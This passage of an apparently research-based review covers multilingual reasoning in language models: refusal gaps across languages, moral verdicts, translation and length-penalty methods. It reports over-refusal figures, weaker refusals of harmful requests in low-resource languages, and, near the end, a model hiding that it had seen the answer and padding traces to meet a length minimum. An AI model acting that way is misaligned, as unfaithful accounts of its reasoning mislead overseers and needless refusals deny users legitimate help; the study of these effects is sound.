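The step that produces the refusal also differs more between languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, or experts. Near the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. At the last layer, the overlap was zero to two. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this may be why refusals fail in one language and not in another, but they did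 not test it directly.

The harm signal may still affect refusals, because cosine similarity compares only the signal's direction, not its strength. In Sarvam-30B, the signal had a strength of 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. If the model refuses only when the signal is strong enough, it would refuse less often in the Indian languages even though it represents harm in the same way. Consistent with this explanation, strengthening the signal while the model wrote turned 65% of its harmful answers in Indian languages into refusals and made it refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

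*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from other models. The models refused harmful requests less often in languages with fewer resources, but still answered harmless ones. Even in languages where the models rarely refused, a simple predictor could often distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations. Restoring refusals required a stronger intervention in languages with fewer resources, which again suggests that the signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal.

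Kompella and Mahajan also found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, run without a reasoning trace, answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Differences in reasoning effort therefore cannot be the only cause of such gaps.

### Whether thinking changes refusals

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared the length of reasoning traces with refusals across languages. The evidence on whether reasoning effort explains the gaps is therefore indirect, and some of it comes from English alone.

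In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests, chosen to be difficult. A simple probe of a model's activation at the first token of its reasoning trace could usually predict whether the model would refuse, though the first word itself was a poor predictor. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time.

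They also tested how early a trace settles the outcome. They cut each trace at various points, had the model write eight final answers from what was left, and calculated

V = 4q(1 − q),

where q is the share of the answers that are refusals. V is 1 if half the answers are refusals and 0 if all the answers agree. With only the first 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, roughly what one would see if 19 of 20 answers agreed. In most cases, then, the rest of the trace made no difference to whether the model refused.

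In 15% to 34% of reasoning traces, the model changed its stance at least once, for example by raising a safety concern after planning to help. These changes can make a trace look more thoughtful, but 71% to 92% of them had no significant effect on the final answer.

Turning thinking on or off changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and it did not reduce both errors in any model. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 answered more requests of both kinds, while gpt-oss-20b refused more. Making the models think longer than they otherwise would did not help either. Thinking did change some outcomes, mostly by reducing one error while increasing the other, so *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) goes too far in citing this research as showing that reasoning tokens do not matter for safety judgments.

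Training models to reason about safety often had the same effect. One method cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its wrongful refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. Ri and colleagues did not compare languages. If their findings hold in other languages, a higher effort setting for Swahili might change how often a model refuses but would be unlikely to make its refusals more accurate.

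*OffTopicEval* (2025) does compare thinking and non-thinking models in English, Chinese and Hindi, but for a different kind of refusal. It tested whether models with a specific job, such as a chatbot for one service, turn away requests outside that job. Models without thinking turned away 73% to 79% of straightforward off-topic requests, while models with thinking turned away only 50% to 56%. The overall score for staying on task was lower with thinking in all three languages. However, off-topic requests are usually harmless, and a model may reasonably treat them differently from dangerous ones.

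Thinking can also make a model more cautious. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused more of them with extended thinking than without. Since the effect's direction differs between models, a developer can't assume that more thinking makes a model safer in any language.

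The language a model reasons in may also affect safety. *Language Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning in a language such as Japanese, rather than in English, helped models detect and reject toxic requests. The effects on safety varied between languages, so this result does not show that reasoning in the user's language is safer in general.

### Giving every language the same trace

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reasoning explains the gap. They gave the model harmful requests in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali, replaced its reasoning trace with the one it had written for the English version, and had it answer in the original language. If shorter or worse traces in those languages caused the gap, the swap should have closed it.

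Replacing the models' own reasoning traces with English ones hardly changed how often they gave harmful answers. Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful answers went from 16.09% to 16.03%, compared with 11.75% for English requests. The rate for Google's Gemma 4 12B went from 8.41% to 7.99%, compared with 4.76% in English. Qwen3-8B did worst in Nepali, where its rate was 27.62% with its own traces and 27.94% with the English ones. With the same reasoning, it was therefore more than twice as likely to give a harmful answer in Nepali as in English.

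The swap equalised the traces' length as well as their content, so it is also the best available evidence that differences in trace length are not the main cause of the gap. It was tested on only two fairly small models, which often reasoned in English even before the swap, so a model that reasons in Nepali might behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues also counted cases in which a safe trace led to an unsafe answer. On MultiJail, Qwen3-8B did this for 0.24% of English requests and 6.67% of Nepali ones, and Gemma did it for 1.90% of English requests and 6.67% of Bengali ones. These cases make up about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's harmful answers in Nepali and 60% of Gemma's in Bengali. The Nepali figure is hard to reconcile with the result of the swap, because if most harmful answers followed unsafe traces, replacing those traces with better ones should have helped. Either the traces written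 for English requests were not much safer, or they had little effect on the model's answers.

To see how much the models used their traces, the researchers measured each trace's contribution to the computation of the answer. At every answer token, a model combines information from all the earlier text. If o_trace is the part of the result that comes from the trace and o_all is the whole, the trace's contribution is

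R = ‖o_trace‖² / ‖o_all‖²,

averaged over the answer's tokens and the later half of the layers. R was lower in the other languages than in English, and the languages with the biggest shortfall tended to have the most harmful answers. This fits the idea that models make less use of their reasoning in those languages, but it is only a correlation. It also seems to conflict with the finding of Zhao and colleagues that answers depended more on the trace outside English. They studied questions with right answers and measured dependence in a different way, so the two results may not be comparable.

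### Moral verdicts in English and Chinese

Moral judgments are a useful comparison because, like refusals, they depend on a model's values. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separates the language a model reads from the language it reasons in. The study used 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In each, someone describes a conflict and the model decides whether that person was in the wrong. In one example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read the story in English but took their side when it read it in Chinese.

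Nine models judged every dilemma in all four combinations of query and trace language. If Y(q, t) is the percentage of "in the wrong" verdicts with query language q and trace language t, the effect of the trace language is

½ ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| ),

and a matching formula gives the effect of the query language. The table shows these effects, averaged over the nine models. It also gives the share of individual verdicts that changed, which is the average of the figures reported for each model.

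| | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from changing the query language | 3.46 points | 3.34 points |
| Shift from changing the trace language | 7.16 points | 6.88 points |
| Verdicts changed by the query language | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Verdicts changed by the trace language | 17.8% | 13.1% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the trace language has about twice the effect of the query language on the overall share of guilty verdicts. However, the query language changed at least as many individual verdicts. The measures differ because opposite changes cancel out in the overall share. If ten verdicts change from guilty to innocent and eight change the other way, 18 verdicts have changed but the number of guilty verdicts falls by only two. Reasoning in Chinese mostly made verdicts more lenient, whereas changing the query language shifted them in both directions. Individual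 changes matter more for refusal consistency, because each user gets a single verdict, not an average.

The factor of two also depends partly on models that did not follow the instruction about which language to reason in. Some kept reasoning in Chinese about Chinese stories when told to use English. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the trace language had 1.46 times the effect of the query language.

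The Chinese traces were about a quarter as long as the English ones, measured in characters. At least part of this gap comes from the writing systems, because English spells a word with several letters while Chinese usually needs only one or two characters. If a faithful Chinese translation has a quarter as many characters as the English text, the traces contain about the same amount of reasoning. If it has a third as many, the Chinese traces contain about three quarters as much. Tokens would be a better unit, since Chinese and English differ much less in tokens than in characters.

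Shorter reasoning might still explain some of the leniency. Lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations, and verdicts were more likely to change when the English and Chinese traces differed more in length. In a regression that controlled for how similar the texts were, each additional 1,000 units of difference in length, presumably characters, was associated with a 4.5-point increase in the chance of a changed verdict.

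This does not show that length was the cause. A model might reason less in Chinese and therefore overlook what the person did wrong. It might instead have learned both more lenient judgments and a more concise style from Chinese text. Complicated dilemmas could also produce both longer traces and less stable verdicts. Telling the models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the differences without removing them, so learned norms may explain some of the differences but probably not all.

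Some of the difference between languages seems to arise after the reasoning, as it did when Zhang and colleagues swapped reasoning traces. When they kept the story in the same language and changed the language of the trace, 19.34% of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas changed. Even among the cases where the reasoning and explanation were most alike in the two languages, 2.93% of verdicts changed.

To isolate the effect of length, Li and colleagues propose either comparing only traces of matching length or asking for a verdict with no reasoning. The first comparison would be meaningful only if it used adjusted lengths. In the second, if models were just as lenient in Chinese without a trace, shorter traces could not explain the leniency. Researchers could run the same tests on refusals by replacing the dilemmas with matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, which would measure both how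 often models comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones.

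## Methods for making effort and results more equal

Developers can narrow the gaps between languages by changing the question the model works from, changing the language it reasons in, improving its reasoning in that language, or adjusting the rewards that affect how long its reasoning traces are. Most of these methods aim for equal accuracy, and several treat languages differently to achieve it. Developers could combine them with the fairer tokenizers, multilingual refusal training and initial thought transfer described earlier.

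### Translating only when it helps

Selective Translation, which uses a detector to find misunderstood questions, needs a first trace before it can decide whether to translate. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, trained the model to make the decision itself and call a translator from within its trace. They had noticed that models often expressed doubt about a question's meaning while reasoning, then gave a confident answer anyway. Their method, LUAR, has three steps:

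1. For each training question, the model writes four answers from the original text and four with an English translation in its trace. Translation counts as useful if it produces at least two more correct answers out of four.
2. The model trains on one correct answer per question, taken from whichever approach was more accurate. This teaches it how to call the translator.
3. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to call. A correct answer earns 1 without the translator, 1.1 with it if translation was useful for that question, and 0.9 if it was not. A wrong answer earns nothing.

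The training questions were in Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the easiest PolyMath problems, including in languages not in the training set.

| Language | Before training | LUAR | Every question translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Korean | 89.6% | 86.7% | 90.9% |
| Telugu | 66.7% | 68.0% | 81.9% |
| Swahili | 32.5% | 89.6% | 84.8% |
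| Yoruba | 8.5% | 56.3% | 78.4% |
| Zulu | 8.0% | 87.2% | 88.5% |

LUAR cut the gap between English and Swahili from 63 points to 6 without lowering accuracy in English. This is close to what Mittelstadt and colleagues ask for, since the worst results rose and the best stayed the same. But Korean lost about three points, and Telugu gained almost nothing, although translating every question would have raised its score by 15 points.

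Across four sets of mathematics and science questions, average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 54.4% while the model translated 20.3% of the questions. Accuracy was 55.4% when all the questions were translated, and 52.7% with Selective Translation, which translated 35.5% of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a translator reached only 46.0%, which supports the earlier evidence that these models often fail because they misread the question. The translator was again GPT-4.1.

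Whether the model calls the translator seems to depend partly on the language and partly on the question. In Zulu, it called the translator for 94.3% of the questions that the original model could reliably solve only with a translation, but also for 59.0% of those it could reliably solve without one. When Kang and Kim deducted 0.1 from the reward for every successful translator call, whether or not the translation was useful, the model called the translator less and average accuracy was only 50.3%.

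Averaged over all ten languages, LUAR cost 7% less per question than the original model, partly because its traces became shorter, while translating everything doubled the cost. But by Kang and Kim's figures, each call to the translator adds about $0.0018 to a question that otherwise costs about $0.0014. Zulu speakers, whose questions usually need the call, would therefore pay more than twice as much for nearly equal accuracy, unless the provider charged everyone the same.

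### Choosing the language of the trace

Translating into English assumes English is the best language for reasoning, which is usually but not always true. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B could solve roughly 3% to 9% of grade-school problems, depending on the language, by reasoning in another language after failing in English. Some of these successes may be luck, since a second attempt in English would also have solved a few.

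Ye and colleagues first taught each model to reason in any of 30 languages on request, using the model's own translations of its reasoning traces. The model then answered each training question twice, reasoning once in English and once in another language. The researchers discarded ties and trained the original model on whichever trace led to the better answer. All the traces came from the model itself, so it learned which language to use without seeing a stronger model's reasoning.

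The gains in mathematics were mostly small. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 76.6% to 77.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 84.0% to 84.4% for Qwen3-32B. The 8B DeepSeek model built on Llama, which was weaker to begin with, improved from 40.4% to 52.2%. The trained Qwen models reasoned in the language of the question more often in languages where the originals had done worst, such as Bengali, Swahili and Thai.

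Ye and colleagues also tested English questions about customs around the world, with models choosing between English and a language associated with each culture. On one test, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for the 4B model, 3.3 for the 14B model and 0.7 for the 32B model. The 4B model recalled fewer cultural facts per trace, but the share that were correct rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. Ye and colleagues argue that this advantage will persist in larger models because the net benefit of switching languages stayed about the same as the models grew, though the small overall gain at 32B makes that less certain.

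This method is meant to improve accuracy and doesn't constrain the language of the reasoning trace, so users may not be able to read the reasoning. They may not be able to read the answer either. After training, the 4B model answered Swahili questions in Swahili only 24% of the time, about as rarely as before.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *AdaMame*, instead trained models to reason in the language of the question. They started with 30,000 traces that GPT-5 nano had written directly in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

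R = c(1 + 2mφ),

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is 1 if the trace is in the language of the question and 0 otherwise, and φ grows from 0.1 to 1 during training. At first, a correct answer earns 1.2 with a matching trace and 1 without, so the model can still explore other languages. By the end, the matching trace earns 3. A wrong answer earns nothing in any language, whereas a separate bonus for matching would reward it.

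The next table gives results on grade-school problems before and after both stages of training. Accuracy is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, and the language score measures how consistently the trace stays in the language of the question. The low-resource group is Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| Model | Languages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Language score before | Language score after |
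|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Low-resource | 15.7% | 39.5% | 39.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Medium-resource | 56.0% | 74.9% | 40.9% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | High-resource | 80.8% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Low-resource | 74.1% | 71.1% | 4.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Medium-resource | 79.5% | 90.9% | 23.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | High-resource | 82.4% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 92.5% |

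Ki and colleagues conclude that lower-resource languages gain most. This was true of the small DeepSeek model, but Qwen3-4B became less accurate in those languages while improving by 13 points in high-resource ones. The gap between the two groups grew from 8 points to nearly 25. On a second test, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose in every group, but it again improved least in the low-resource languages.

The training may not be the main cause of the wider gap. Telling the untrained Qwen3-4B to reason in the language of the question raised its high-resource accuracy to 91.3% and produced a 22-point gap, although the instruction hardly changed the language of its traces. Its original scores may therefore understate what it could do in high-resource languages. Either way, the method made the traces much easier for users to read but did not make this model's accuracy more equal. When Ki and colleagues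 weighted language matching more heavily in the reward, the language score rose further but accuracy fell.

### Improving reasoning in the language itself

Reinforcement learning works poorly in languages where a model almost never finds the right answer, because it then has few successes to learn from. Crosslingual self-distillation, which Liu and colleagues developed, gives the model feedback on every token instead. The same model plays two parts. The student sees a problem in, say, Zulu and writes a trace in Zulu. The teacher, a fixed copy of the model, sees the Zulu problem, its English translation and a solution in English. Training reduces the average difference between their predictions along the student's trace,

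loss = (1/N) Σ D(teacherₙ, studentₙ),

where N is the number of tokens in the trace and D measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are at token n. Suppose the student gives the correct next number a probability of 30%, and the teacher, having seen the solution, gives it 80%. Training raises the student's figure, even if the student's final answer was wrong.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 500 problems translated into 17 African languages. The table shows the average share of grade-school problems that each model solved in at least one of 12 attempts.

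| Model | Training | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 7.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 1.7B | Self-distillation | 13.2% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| 4B | None | 13.7% | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| 4B | Self-distillation | 18.2% | 19.5% | 20.6% |
| 8B | None | 14.7% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| 8B | Self-distillation | 18.1% | 21.2% | 23.6% |

The trained 8B model did better with 2,048 tokens than the original did with 4,096, so training helped more than doubling the token limit. Its advantage over the original grew from 3.4 points at the smallest limit to 4.1 at the largest. For the 4B model, the advantage shrank from 4.4 points to 1.4, which suggests that training and extra tokens partly solved the same problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning left all three models almost unchanged at 4,096 tokens.

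The benefit was uneven across languages. With 4,096 tokens, the 8B model's score rose from 16.0% to 27.6% in Zulu and from 9.6% to 22.4% in Ewe, but barely changed in Igbo, where it ended at 4.0%, and fell from 69.2% to 66.8% in Swahili. Some of the improvement came not from better reasoning but from the model stating its answer in the required format before the tokens ran out, which still helps users when limits are tight.

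Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on the medium PolyMath problems, where lower-resource languages gained most. Its score rose by 32.0 points in Swahili and 32.8 in Telugu, with smaller gains in Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Because the teacher is the same model, the method can bring out abilities the model already has in English but can't add much knowledge of a language it hardly knows.

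More training data is another remedy. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, translated about 500,000 English examples with long reasoning traces into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, then trained a separate 8B Qwen3 model for each language. As the training data grew from about 100 million to 10 billion tokens, the average gap between Swahili and the four high-resource languages fell from roughly 18 percentage points to 7.

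They also trained a second model for each language on the same questions and answers, but with English traces. Models that reasoned in the language of the question scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower on average than these English-trace models across five tests of mathematics, science, knowledge and programming. Earlier experiments found much larger losses, probably because they used prompts or small amounts of training data to change the trace language. On AIME contest problems, the two sets of models still differed by 5 to 7 points in the high-resource languages and 12 in Swahili.

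Lasbordes and colleagues trained on the same number of tokens in each language, but a token carries less content in Swahili than in English, so the Swahili model was taught less. They also dropped examples longer than 32,768 tokens, which removed more examples in languages with inefficient tokenization. The Swahili model also still had trouble understanding questions in Swahili. It scored 5.5 points higher when the questions were in English, even though its training on reasoning had been entirely in Swahili. For French, the difference was 1.4 points.

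Lasbordes and colleagues' other method, layer swap, needs no further training. Training had changed the middle layers most similarly across languages, and LLaMA's difficulty signal also transfers best between languages in the middle layers. They therefore copied layers 13 to 22 of the English model's 36 layers into each of the other models and kept those models' outer layers, which handle more of the language-specific work. In the Chinese model, this made about 60% of traces switch to English, so they copied only layers 13 to 20 there.

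The swap closed all of the remaining gap to English reasoning in Spanish, 89% of it in French, 83% in German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. The reasoning traces stayed in the user's language. For Swahili, average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 69.1%, compared with 70.5% for the model that reasoned in English. This method makes accuracy more equal without disadvantaging English speakers, but it requires a separate model for each language.

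Training on reasoning can also damage other abilities. Jinnai trained an 8B model to reason in Japanese, starting from Swallow, a version of Qwen3 with extra training on Japanese text. All of the resulting model's traces contained Japanese, even when the instructions were in English. The extra Japanese text was essential, because the standard Qwen3-8B used Japanese in only 3.1% of its traces after 15,000 steps of similar training.

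The Japanese-reasoning model was at best about as accurate as models that reasoned in English, and it did worse than Swallow on three tests of moral and cultural judgment. It scored 86.7% to Swallow's 88.3% on everyday moral situations in Japan, 72.2% to 75.9% on translated situations from English-speaking countries, and 85.8% to 97.9% on a test of cultural bias. Because the model also scored lower on the translated test, Jinnai suspects that training mostly on mathematics, programming and logic weakened its social judgment in general. This result is compatible with the gains from x1, which was trained on cultural questions and selected its reasoning language case by case.

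*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows that whether training appears to save effort depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The paper measures reasoning in words because Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English with the tested models' tokenizers. After training, the median trace on the Greek benchmark fell from 1,788 tokens to 586 for a Qwen model, hardly changed for an Nvidia model, and rose from 396 to 640 for gpt-oss. This increase made the Greek version of gpt-oss more expensive to run.

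The Greek experiments also give a reason to distrust small improvements from any of these methods. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a spread of 7.7 points. Other models may vary less, but this spread is far larger than x1's gain of about one point in mathematics for Qwen3-4B. It also exceeds the 6.9 points by which the released Qwen model trailed the original on the full Greek benchmark, so that loss is uncertain too.

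### Length penalties that allow for tokenization

Developers also use rewards to make traces shorter. *DLER* (2025) reports cutting output by over 70% with a simple length limit during training. Such penalties usually count raw tokens. In *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025), for example, the credit for a correct answer falls to zero at a fixed number of tokens. *ReasonXL* (2026) sets one limit of 8,192 tokens for training in German, Italian, Spanish and French. These languages need fairly similar numbers of tokens for the same text, but the same limit would be much tighter in Thai or Telugu.

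A simple reward of this kind gives a correct answer

R = 1 − T/L,

where T is the number of tokens in the trace and L is the limit, and gives a wrong answer nothing. Suppose L is 8,000. In this invented example, a short trace takes 1,000 tokens in English and is right 70% of the time, while a trace with twice the content is right 85% of the time. A second language has the same accuracy but a premium of 2.5, close to Thai's on the Qwen3 tokenizer, and the model reasons in the language of the question. The table gives the average reward.

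| Trace | English | Second language, raw tokens | Second language, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 70% correct | 0.70 × (1 − 1,000/8,000) = 0.61 | 0.70 × (1 − 2,500/8,000) = 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Long, 85% correct | 0.85 × (1 − 2,000/8,000) = 0.64 | 0.85 × (1 − 5,000/8,000) = 0.32 | 0.64 |

In English, the longer trace gets the higher reward if it raises accuracy from 70% to at least 82%. It does, so training favours the more accurate reasoning. In the second language, the longer trace would have to raise accuracy to 128%, which is impossible, so training favours the shorter trace, even though it is 15 points less accurate.

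The corrected reward replaces T with the adjusted trace length, T/p, where p is the premium:

R = 1 − T/(pL).

The hard limit on generation also has to rise from 8,000 to 20,000 tokens in the second language, or it will still cut off traces that the reward allows. This serves the standards of equal adjusted length and equal responsiveness but makes tokens and cost less equal. The developer also needs a premium measured on text similar to the traces. Even an accurate premium doesn't account for the extra steps the model may need to reach the answer in some languages.

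Another approach avoids premiums by comparing answers to the same question. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty that depends on

z = (T − μ)/s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to that question. If every trace is in the same language, a premium multiplies T, μ and s alike and cancels out. A correct answer then earns 1 − α/(1 + e^−z), where α sets the strength of the penalty.

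The premium does not cancel if the model answers the same question with traces in different languages. Suppose half the correct traces for a Thai question are in English and take 1,000 tokens, while the others contain the same reasoning in Thai and take 2,500. The mean is 1,750 and the standard deviation is 750, so z is −1 for the English traces and +1 for the Thai ones. With α at 0.5, the English traces earn 0.87 and the Thai ones 0.63. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, whose training reward includes a bonus of 0.1 when the question, trace and answer are all in one language. With that bonus, the Thai traces would still earn only 0.73, and training would push the model towards English. Dividing each trace's length by its language's premium before calculating z would make the traces count as equally long.

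### Accuracy or a trace the user can read

English speakers get the most accurate reasoning in a language they can read, while other users often have to choose between accuracy and a language they can read. None of the 1,000 traces that the original Qwen model wrote for Greek questions was at least 90% Greek, so a user who didn't know English could not have checked them. LUAR makes answers much more accurate for Swahili speakers, but only by moving more of the reasoning into English.

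How much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in a language the user can read depends on the task and the training. The average loss of 3.5 points that Lasbordes and colleagues found in Swahili may be acceptable to a student who wants to follow each step, and layer swap reduces it to 1.4. On contest problems, Swahili reasoning was still about 9 points behind after the swap, so someone who only needs the answer would do better with English. In Greek, a comparison that used the same questions and answer language found a difference of only 1.4 points between reasoning in Greek and in English, well within the noise.

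A readable trace is also less useful if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. While preparing training data, Jinnai gave a model the correct answer, and the model wrote reasoning that appeared to work towards that answer without mentioning that it had seen it. The finished Japanese model began 84.8% of its traces with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem, probably because this was an easy way to meet a minimum length during training. Users can still catch a wrong calculation or a misread question in such a trace, but it may not be a full record of the model's reasoning.

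Letting users choose the language a model reasons in would avoid imposing one policy on everyone, but models do not yet follow that choice reliably. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, the Greek-trained version of Qwen did so 44.8% of the time, the gpt-oss version did so 62.5% of the time, and the two Nvidia models never did.
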